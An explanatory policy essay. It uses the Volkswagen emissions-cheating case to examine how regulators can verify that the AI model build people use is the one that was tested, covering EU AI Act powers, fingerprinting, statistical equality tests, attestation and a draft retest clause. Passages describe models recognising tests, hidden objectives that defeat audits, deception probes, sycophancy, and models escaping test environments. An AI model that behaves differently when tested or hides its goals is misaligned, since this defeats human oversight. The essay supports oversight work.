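Volkswagen deceived car regulators for years, even though anyone could buy the cars. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which harm health, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency counted about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

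In a laboratory emissions test, a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stays almost still. Volkswagen's software used signs like these to recognise the test. In 2014, a West Virginia University team and its partner, the International Council on Clean Transportation, found reason to doubt that the cars were as clean on the road, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts. The team had driven diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times.

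The road tests showed that something was wrong but did not reveal the software. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015 because American regulators had the power to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models and made clear that they would do so without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and pay another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Within a week of its first formal notice to the company, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software.

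The EU had been preparing an on-road test before the scandal and made it binding afterward. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to meet a limit for nitrogen oxides on public roads as well as in the laboratory, and since September 2019 the requirement has applied to all new cars. If L is the laboratory limit and CF an allowance for the less controlled conditions, called the conformity factor, the result on the road must satisfy

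E ≤ CF × L.

The factor began at 2.1, so a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit up to 168 on the road. Later rules brought the factor closer to 1. Even with the generous factor of 2.1, a car that emitted 15 times the limit would have failed.

The EU also strengthened tests of cars already in use. National authorities must check vehicles in service, and accredited independent laboratories can test them too. Since September 2020, each member state has also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, though not every check concerns emissions. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. These checks make cheating harder because the manufacturer doesn't choose the car and can't easily prepare it for the test.

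Cars now also change after sale, because manufacturers send them software updates. Under a United Nations regulation that the EU applies to new cars, manufacturers have to assess whether an update affects the approval and keep records that link the approved vehicle type to its software versions. Updating cars is still much slower than changing a hosted AI model, because the manufacturer has to deliver the update to every car, and a car in a test laboratory stays the same unless someone updates it.

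Volkswagen submitted the same software that its customers received, but the software behaved differently during the test. A rule requiring the company to test the product it sold would therefore not have prevented the fraud. AI evaluations face a similar problem, even when nobody designs a model to behave differently during tests. In Apollo Research's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra often reasoned that it was being tested. Testing the deployed build removes one source of error, but testers also need tasks that look like ordinary use.

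An AI inspector can copy part of the road test by opening an ordinary account and asking questions without identifying themselves. This would work for testing a public chatbot's refusals or sycophancy, but not for testing Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI restricts to selected users, or builds that a company uses only internally. The West Virginia researchers also had an unusually large effect to detect. If a chatbot's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 83% to 78%, a tester would need about 1,000 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. A company might notice an account that sent so many.

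Even if a test of this kind succeeded, the inspector would have less to examine than the car researchers had. The researchers could keep the Volkswagen, drive it again and analyze its engine software. A ChatGPT subscriber receives only answers, and OpenAI can change the build before the next question.

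## Checking which configuration is running: legal powers and technical means

Regulators can ask a developer for much more than a subscriber gets. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, in an extreme case, make the provider withdraw it. But it still has to confirm that the build it examines is the one people use.

### The Commission's powers over models

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can begin by requesting a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask Anthropic for a list of the Fable 5.1 builds served in the EU, each build's system prompt and classifiers, and the dates they changed. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

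Documents may not show which build is running, but the Commission can also evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows such evaluations either to check compliance, when the information from an earlier request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The second ground does not depend on an earlier request, so the Commission could test the model without one if it suspected that a new build had made cyberattacks easier.

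Article 92 mentions access through an API, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. It lets the European Commission demand the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. However, its decision requesting access must specify the components it wants, so a request for the weights alone would not cover the classifiers.

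The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. A provider that can't see the questions can't easily prepare a build to answer them, which removes one way of imitating Volkswagen's test software. But the provider still sets up the connection, so it could connect the Commission to the build from its own assessment and the public to a different one. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help expose this if inspectors could trace a public request to the machine that answered it.

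The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This sensible precaution may complicate the choice of experts, because organisations with experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request measures from a provider if it finds a problem. Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission can use point (a) to make a provider test a particular build. The Commission can request mitigation if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can ask the provider to restrict,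 withdraw or recall the model.

A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. Although this depends on the provider making an offer, it might be the most practical way to secure tests of deployed builds, because a commitment could specify which changes to a classifier or toolset require a test.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there appears at first sight to be an infringement. A developer can easily withdraw a hosted model by switching off access, but withdrawing openly released weights would leave every downloaded copy in place.

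The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine. For a provider with worldwide annual turnover T, it is

max(3% × T, €15 million).

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act, refuses access for an evaluation or gives misleading information. A provider could therefore be fined for a false answer about which build was running, even if the build was safe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

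The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the period, normally up to ten years in total. Few builds stay in service that long, and Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly require providers to keep old builds in working order, so the Commission could still have time to fine a provider over a release that nobody can test any more.

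### The Omnibus and systems built by the model's own provider

The Act has separate rules for supervising AI models and the systems that use them, such as ChatGPT. The original text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. As the European Commission's *Article 75* shows, the 2026 Omnibus gave the office exclusive competence over these systems and extended the rule to companies in the same group. The Omnibus also added systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions for areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

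Another new provision gives the AI Office better ways to find out what is running. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and retain the data needed to assess compliance. It can also inspect remotely or on site, copy records, seal premises and question staff. On-site inspections cover only premises in the EU, so remote inspections may be more useful when a company keeps its engineers and servers elsewhere.

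Article 75a also refers to the powers in Article 14(4) of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include acquiring samples under a cover identity. For a hosted service, that could mean testing the model through an ordinary subscription, which is the closest the Act comes to the road tests of Volkswagen's cars.

These powers exist to enforce the Act's rules for systems, such as its ban on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. They do not extend the duty to evaluate a model to the whole product. But the office may use the information it collects for the Act's purposes generally. If an inspection of ChatGPT revealed that OpenAI had skipped a required assessment, the office could probably use the evidence in a case about the model.

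National authorities still supervise most systems that other companies build on a provider's model. If they can't get the information they need about the model behind a high-risk system, they can ask the AI Office, which must within 30 days supply what it considers relevant. A national authority can also ask the office to act against a system that the office itself supervises. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the build behind a name such as chat-latest could change several times in that period.

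### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That may be when the requests were announced, because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

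One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. It is unclear how many developers received the safety requests. Mondaq gives a figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright requests alone, while Boursorama gives that figure for both sets together. The Commission did not name the recipients.

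Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about a system. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and providers can be fined for not complying with a request under it. The title alone therefore doesn't make answering voluntary.

On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) also reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. It may have known, but the public could not tell which versions the warning covered.

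The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would make it less dependent on developers' own results. But if the Commission received only the weights, it would be testing a copy without the prompts, filters and serving software that users encounter.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that, as of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests. The article notes that the requests do not establish a violation. They are also an early step, well short of testing a model under Article 92.

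### What a state attorney general can demand

American attorneys general can investigate companies too, but their powers mostly concern documents and testimony. Under California's Government Code, the Attorney General can subpoena records and witnesses when investigating a possible violation of state law. The office could ask OpenAI for its deployment logs, test results and the messages in which staff approved a release. If OpenAI refused, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

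SB 53 adds no express power to run tests on a developer's internal systems or inspect its servers. The Attorney General could try to get technical access through a lawsuit, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. A judge might allow an expert to examine the service under confidentiality rules. This would take time, and the company would probably object that the examination would expose trade secrets.

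| | Commission, for models | AI Office, for systems under Article 75 | California's Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and explanations | By request | By request or decision | By subpoena |
| Technical access | API, weights and hosting infrastructure | By order | No express power in SB 53 |
| Orders to retain data | None in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes | No express power in SB 53 |
| On-site inspections | None in Articles 91 to 93 | On premises in the EU | No express power in SB 53 |
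| Withdrawal from the market | Yes | Yes | No express power in SB 53 |

Authorities can act without knowing which version of a model caused the harm. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that after Grok produced sexualised images of minors, a group of state attorneys general demanded corrective action and the Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. To check whether a fix had worked, however, officials would have needed to distinguish the faulty version from its replacement.

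### OpenAI's fingerprint field

OpenAI's older API returns a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration behind an answer. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether the field was stable enough to identify what an evaluator had tested. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values for six model names, including four dated snapshots. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from one American account, with the temperature at zero and all other settings fixed. Only the time varied, so any changes in the field had to come from OpenAI.

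| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, general name | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, general name | 7.2% | 223 |

*Based on 11,600 observations for each name, from Ristea and Mavroudis.*

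Even the most stable snapshot returned 37 values. The chance that two randomly chosen observations match is the sum of the squares of each value's share, which can't exceed the largest share. Two random observations of the May 2024 snapshot would therefore match at most 18.8% of the time. Someone who compared an answer from the day of an evaluation with one from a month later would usually have seen two different values.

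The field did contain some information about routing. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot, about 94% of that snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that the name points to that snapshot. The May and November snapshots shared no values with any other name. The field could therefore help tell snapshots apart, but it couldn't confirm that a snapshot was still running in the same configuration.

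A new value does not prove that the model behaves differently. OpenAI does not publicly document exactly what the field covers, and a request might get a new value just because it reached a different type of server. Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference unstable when one name leads to "materially different" configurations. Their figures count values of the field, not differences between answers, so the counts alone can't establish that the configurations were materially different.

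The opposite error is also possible. If the field doesn't cover classifiers, OpenAI could loosen one without changing the value. Changes in serving software can also matter, as the fault in GPT-6 Sol's image encoding showed. OpenAI has now deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

### Comparing answers from two services

Researchers can also compare a model's answers instead of relying on the provider's labels. Entirely different models are the easiest to tell apart. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, LLMmap, a 2025 method, used eight specially written questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. It could reveal that a host had swapped one company's model for another's, but it might not detect a small update to the same model.

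Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) treat the problem as a test of model equality. Let P be the distribution of answers from a trusted reference copy and Q the distribution from the API. The null hypothesis is P = Q. One standard way to test it is to send the same prompts to both, collect several answers to each and calculate a distance D between the two sets. A program then shuffles the answers between the sets B times and recalculates the distance each time. If K of the shuffled distances are at least as large as D, the p-value is

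p = (K + 1) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles and K = 9, p is 0.01. A value that low is evidence that the API's answers and the reference copy's answers come from different distributions.

The tester needs a reference copy of the model. Anyone can make one from openly released weights, so this method suits checks on hosts such as Together AI and Groq. For a closed model such as Astra, only OpenAI and those it gives access can generate reference answers. The Commission could demand that access under Article 92 and then run a test that most outside researchers can't.

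Small changes are harder to detect. Suppose a provider sends a share q of requests to another model whose answers have the distribution R. The API's distribution becomes

Q = (1 − q)P + qR.

If a provider uses a different model for a fraction q of requests, the answers users receive are a mixture from the two models. Under a common distance measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between this mixture and the original model's answers is q times the distance between the two models' answers. The number of answers needed to detect the replacement grows roughly with 1/q². If 100 answers would reveal a complete replacement, about 10,000 might be needed to reveal a replacement for a tenth of requests.

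Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A regulator that ran an independent test every week at the 5% significance level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the service never changed. Using a 0.1% level would reduce this to about 5%, but the regulator would need more answers to detect a real change.

A provider can also try to defeat the tests. Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded that software-only methods were unreliable against subtle substitutions. Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a rank-based test to resist evasion. Such a test can rank the API's answer among answers from the reference copy by a score, such as each answer's probability under the reference model. If both services run the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so a departure from that pattern suggests that the API may be running a different model.

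A provider that knows the test questions could adjust a new build to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that testers make their requests look like ordinary traffic and spread them across accounts and locations. They also suggest keeping some questions secret and publishing the rest so that others can repeat the test. If only the answers to the secret questions changed, the provider might have adapted to the public set.

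The test questions also have to cover the part of the service that changed. Loosening a biology classifier would not affect answers about cooking or history. Testers would need to ask about sensitive biology, and a company might suspend an account that often asks such questions. A tester who avoids them may confirm that the weights are the same but miss the more important change to the classifier.

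### Tying an answer to a tested build

Attestation works from inside the provider's servers, using hardware to prove which software and weights produced an answer. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that keeps the rest of the machine from secretly altering the program inside. It also uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. For Fable 5.1, the process could work like this:

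1. Anthropic calculates hashes of the weights, system prompt, classifiers and serving software.
2. An evaluator tests that build and records the hashes in the report.
3. Anthropic loads the same files into the trusted environment, and the hardware measures them.
4. The environment creates a signing key. The hardware issues a signed report that links the key to the measured files.
5. The service uses the key to sign each answer. The signature also covers the question and a fresh random number, so that Anthropic can't reuse an old answer.
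6. A regulator or user checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those in the evaluator's report.

If everything matches, the checker has strong evidence that the tested build produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis think this would protect against routine changes, different builds for different users and deliberate concealment. But the provider must set up the environment correctly and run it honestly. The method does not protect against a provider that controls the entire attestation process.

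A match identifies the build that answered but doesn't establish that the build is safe, and it covers only the components the hardware measured. If Anthropic ran a classifier on an ordinary server outside the trusted environment, it could replace the classifier without changing the hash. Checking the answers one account receives also reveals little about the answers another receives, so users' own software would have to verify signatures to protect everyone.

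A single hash for the whole build would change after a harmless software update just as it would after further training, and a service as varied as the ones in the system_fingerprint study might have dozens of valid hashes. Separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, classifiers and serving software would show which part had changed, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether the change mattered.

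Ristea and Mavroudis see cost as the main obstacle. Providers would need suitable hardware, extensive engineering and a way to manage the keys. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider it feasible today to run some audits of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in trusted environments. They think the overhead would be prohibitive for models with more than 405 billion, but give no figure. Their citations include 2025 work on safety benchmarks in trusted environments and 2026 work on auditing proprietary models.

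Zero-knowledge proofs could establish a similar link without trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then proves to a checker, still without revealing the weights, that it knows weights matching the commitment and that the model with those weights produces a given answer to a given question. But generating such a proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, so proving every answer would be impractical for a large chatbot.

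Spot checks would be more realistic. The developer could commit to a log of its answers before a regulator chose some of them at random for proof. If an undeclared build had produced a share q of the answers, n proofs would catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 1%, 300 proofs would give about a 95% chance. The developer would have to commit to the log first; otherwise it could leave out the answers it could not prove.

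### Whether tests can verify what companies claim

Knowing which build is running doesn't answer every question about its safety. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests and red-teaming can't verify that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model without one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the point more precise:

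odds of a hidden objective after passing = odds before × P(pass | hidden objective) / P(pass | none).

If deceptive and honest models both always pass, the fraction is 1 and the test provides no evidence. If a deceptive model sometimes makes mistakes, a pass is some evidence of honesty. Suppose a deceptive model has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, while an honest model always passes. The deceptive model would pass all 20 about 12% of the time, so a clean record would cut the odds that a model is deceptive to roughly an eighth of what they were. The objection is therefore strongest when the model can reliably recognise tests.

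Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access a law's evidence depends on and the access independent evaluators can get. They rated 21 laws, codes and other frameworks on this gap. They think special access arrangements could partly close it for Article 55, but they gave SB 53 their worst rating because its claims depend on access that evaluators do not have at scale.

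Seth and Sankarapu's rating of SB 53 relies on a demanding reading of the law, which doesn't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They accept that a company can comply while the gap remains, but they wrongly say SB 53 dropped civil penalties.

The ratings also reflect the access that outside evaluators had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The July 2026 implementing regulation gives the Commission the right to demand much more access, including to weights and the system's internal state. That narrows the gap in access for the EU's own evaluations, though researchers still need reliable ways to interpret what they find inside a model.

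One method they recommend is the linear probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of a concept in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-positive rate. Deception might be much rarer in ordinary use than in the study. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A probe could help people choose which answers to examine, but a probe on its own would be a weak basis for certifying a build.

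Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the reasonable objection that many laws deliberately rely on documented procedures and incident reports because complete verification is impossible. They consider this approach inadequate for claims about hidden properties. It works better for identifying a build, because the company usually knows which files it has put on its servers and can record them.

### What records and witnesses can add

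A deployment log can record which files the company loaded onto which servers, when it did so and who approved the change. To make later editing visible, each entry can include the hash of the previous one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ).

Here H is the hash function and hₜ is the hash after entry t. If the company sends the latest hash to a regulator every day, it can't alter an older entry without breaking the chain. It could still leave a change out of the log. A log that relied on staff to record their own changes might have missed the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt. Automatic records from the servers would be harder to avoid.

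If a manager at OpenAI had to sign a statement that the public build matched the one in the Model Report, they would have a reason to check the log and would probably ask engineers for evidence. The AI Act's fines for misleading information and SB 53's ban on false statements would add some pressure. But an honest manager could still sign a false statement if the log was incomplete, so inspectors would need to compare the log with what the servers are running.

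Employees may know about differences between the evaluated and deployed configurations that logs don't record. An engineer might notice that evaluators had received an older checkpoint, or that a filter was off for one group of customers. California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws protect safety staff who report violations, but even there, relying on employees works only if someone notices the problem and is willing to report it.

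The Commission could combine these kinds of evidence to check, for example, whether the build behind chat-latest on 24 November was one that OpenAI had assessed. It could request the deployment log under Article 91, obtain the assessed build under Article 92 and generate reference answers from that build. It could then compare those with answers saved from ordinary accounts on 24 November and question OpenAI about any difference. A state attorney general could save public answers and subpoena the log, but would probably need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to get the reference answers.

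Both authorities would have to save the public answers routinely, including from builds that nobody yet had reason to suspect. If they waited, OpenAI might replace the build before they could collect its answers.

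## What a rule on deployed builds would need to say, and what it would cost

Evidence of which build OpenAI ran on a given day has limited use unless a rule required OpenAI to test that build. No frontier AI law contains such a rule, though some older product laws come closer to requiring this.

| Regime | Object assessed | Who chooses the version | Trigger for a new assessment | Outside check | Sanction |
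|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose models, under the Code | The model, in the versions that together create the systemic risk | The provider, within the Code's rules | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Outside evaluators in most cases; the Commission can also test | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal |
| EU high-risk AI systems | The whole system, for its intended purpose | The provider, which must assess the system it sells | A substantial modification | Supervision by authorities; self-assessment for most stand-alone systems | Fines; withdrawal |
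| California (SB 53) | Whatever the developer's framework promises to assess | The developer | None in the law; a substantial modification needs a new report | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | As in California | The developer | As in California | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (SB 315) | As in California, plus the developer's compliance | The developer | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditor from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
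| US medical software | The device | The maker, subject to FDA review | A significant change outside the authorised plan | FDA review before sale | Seizure; a halt to sales |
| EU car emissions | A car on the road | Inspectors, for cars in use | A new type of car; regular checks of cars in use | Authorities and accredited laboratories | Up to €30,000 per vehicle |

Only the car rules regularly let inspectors pick the item to test. Under the other rules, the company usually picks it, although when the Commission evaluates a model, it can choose for itself.

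### The four releases under all three sets of rules

Suppose the EU rules, SB 53 and SB 315 had applied in full to the four releases, and that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all met the size thresholds and signed the Code.

| Release or change | EU Act and Code | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | New test only if OpenAI had counted sycophancy as a systemic risk | Probably nothing | Probably nothing until the audit |
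| GPT-4o's edited prompt and rollback | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Grok's altered prompt, May 2025 | Nothing beforehand; possibly a new assessment afterwards | Nothing | Nothing until the audit |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Possibly a new assessment and an incident report | Nothing | Nothing |
| GPT-6 Astra at release | New test and Model Report | New disclosure | New disclosure |
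| Wider access to Astra's cyber abilities | New test if the restriction had helped to justify the release | New disclosure if OpenAI considers the change substantial | As under SB 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | New test, but not necessarily a separate one for each | New disclosure | New disclosure |

Samwald and colleagues list hateful content, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among the risks that the Code's signatories must consider when identifying systemic risks. xAI would therefore have had to consider both Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and its later images. It could still have concluded that neither risk was systemic, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can produce such images.

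The Code's rules on serious incidents might have helped more. If a model's involvement leads to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the signatory normally has 15 days to send an initial report. A later report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and any failure of the safeguards. The AI Office could have learned from such a report on the images which layer of Grok had failed. The Omnibus ban on systems that produce such images would have applied more directly, but it requires adequate safeguards rather than a test of each build.

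For Astra, SB 53 would also have made some testing enforceable, because OpenAI promises in its compliance framework to run evaluations before deployment. It is less certain that the wider cyber access would have required testing. If OpenAI had told the AI Office that the risk was acceptable partly because few people could use Astra's full cyber abilities, giving many more people access to them would have called for a new assessment. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have decided, at least initially, whether the same weights with looser safeguards were a "substantially modified" model.

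All three sets of rules cover a major new model reasonably well. But they would probably have required nothing before the GPT-4o update or the edits to Grok's prompt, even though both changed what users received within hours.

### The parts of a workable rule

A rule has to define which components make up a build. The Code's glossary mentions fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, and a definition should add the system prompt, inference settings and serving software. It should not treat every routine difference between servers as a new build, since a single GPT-4.1 model name returned 223 fingerprint values in two months.

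**Material changes.** The Code gives examples of material changes but sets no numerical threshold. It does require signatories to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and to leave a safety margin for later improvements and for evaluations that don't bring out the model's full capabilities. A revised Code could treat a change as material if it might use up that margin. This would tie the test to risk, but the company would have to estimate a change's effect before measuring it, so the rule would still need a list of automatic triggers.

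**Full and partial retests.** After a material change, the developer should have to repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect.

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Further training | Full, on the version with the fewest safeguards and on a served build from each access tier |
| A tool that lets the model act on other systems | Full for the affected risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control |
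| A looser classifier or wider access | Attacks on the remaining safeguards; old capability results can stand |
| A new system prompt or persona | Short tests of refusals, manipulation and sycophancy |
| Compression or new serving software | Short tests of refusals and accuracy |
| More servers of the same type | None; an entry in the record |

The access outside evaluators need depends on how the model has changed, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators see only the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning, which might be enough for a minor update. For a significant jump in capability, they would also get limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. Full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, might suit a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. Matching the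 level to the change would save time, but someone has to classify the change first, and a developer may call an update minor before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

**A dated record.** Signatories of the Code already add a changelog with a version number and date when they update a Model Report. They must also keep documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A rule could require the changelog to list every build, the dates it was in service, the users who received it and the evaluation that covers it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep stable access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. The developer would then have to keep the old build usable as well as keeping its records.

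**Access for inspectors.** An inspector needs access to both the evaluated build and the served one. Signatories to the Code agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they admit after a model's release, provided that the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A new rule could extend this protection to inspectors and approved researchers who use ordinary accounts. Otherwise, a company might suspend the account of someone who asks hundreds of questions about viruses.

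The rule must let developers release a fix for ongoing harm before they finish testing. The exception should be narrow, because a hurried change can create new problems.

### A sample clause

The following draft combines these parts. Its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. A build is a model's weights together with the system prompt, tools, safeguards, inference settings and serving software that a provider supplies to a group of users.
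> 2. Before serving a build, the provider shall record its start date, users and components, and the evaluation that covers it.
> 3. The provider shall complete a full evaluation before serving a build that, since the last full evaluation, (a) has had further training, (b) has gained a tool that lets it act outside the conversation, (c) can use at least 50% more inference compute, or (d) has lost or loosened a safeguard that the risk assessment relies on. The provider may reuse an earlier result if it has evidence that the change did not affect that result.
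> 4. For any other change to a component, the provider shall run short tests on the affected builds and compare the results with those of the last full evaluation. If harmful answers have increased by more than a margin fixed in advance, paragraph 3 applies.
> 5. The provider may serve a build before testing it if the provider is responding to harm already under way and the build adds no training, tool or access. The provider shall notify the authority within two business days and finish the tests within ten. A return to an evaluated build needs no new test.
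> 6. The provider shall keep each fully evaluated build in working order for two years, and give inspectors access to it and to the builds in service.

Under paragraph 5, OpenAI could have edited GPT-4o's system prompt on Sunday 27 April 2025 without testing it first, and notified the authority by Tuesday. Monday's rollback would have needed no test if OpenAI had fully evaluated the earlier model. But the draft would still have required OpenAI to test the edited build after withdrawing it. That duty should lapse once a build is withdrawn, unless the build caused an incident that needs investigating.

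xAI's July 2025 instruction on politically incorrect claims did not respond to harm under way, so paragraph 4 would have required short tests first. They would have helped only if they included prompts likely to produce hateful answers. For that reason, the authority should choose at least some of the questions.

**A new tool.** If OpenAI gave Astra a tool to run code on a user's computer, paragraph 3 would require a full evaluation of the affected risks. A calculator would need only short tests. Web search is harder to classify, because a model that only reads pages can still send out information in the web addresses it requests. The clause would be clearer if it covered any tool that connects to a network.

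The draft also covers only tools the provider supplies. OpenAI's Agents API lets business customers replace tools during a session, and OpenAI cannot test every tool a customer might connect. But it can test the model with demanding examples of the kinds of tool it allows, much as signatories to the Code are supposed to match the expected context of use in their tests.

A new checkpoint produced by further training always triggers paragraph 3. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have reused its biology results if new checks showed no change. Even a full evaluation would have missed the update's main problem, sycophancy, unless it included a test for it.

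A 4-bit copy of an existing checkpoint has had no further training, so it would need short tests under paragraph 4. If a separate host made the copy, the clause would apply only if the law also counted that host as a provider.

### Which parts need a new law

The EU could add most of this without amending the AI Act. The Commission can explain in guidelines how it interprets an existing duty, and a revised Code can add commitments for signatories.

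| Part | What the EU has now | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a build | "Versions" that may differ in fine-tuning, tools and safeguards | Guidelines, or a fuller glossary in the Code |
| Material changes | Examples without numbers | Examples in guidelines; fixed triggers in a revised Code |
| Full and partial retests | Full assessments, plus lighter tests at points the signatory chooses | Minimum tests in a revised Code |
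| Dated record | A changelog for updates to the Model Report | A record of every build in a revised Code |
| Inspectors' access | Broad access for the Commission | A duty to preserve old builds in a revised Code |
| Urgent fixes | Extra time for some reports, but not for the assessment of a deliberate material change | Guidelines for fixes that only reduce risk; a revised Code for other cases |

A revised Code would commit only its signatories, so the EU would need a binding measure to impose the same detailed duties on everyone.

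California would need a statute for all six parts. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a reproduction of the enacted text, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that designate equivalent federal rules, chiefly for incident reporting. The office cannot use that power to define a build or order a test. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports.

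A developer could also try out the sample clause by adding it to its frontier AI framework. The Attorney General could then enforce the clause until the developer removed it.

There is some support for amending SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while frontier models are being trained and evaluated. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that bypass internal security controls. Both proposals respond to models escaping their test environments, and neither would require OpenAI to retest a build after changing a prompt or a filter.

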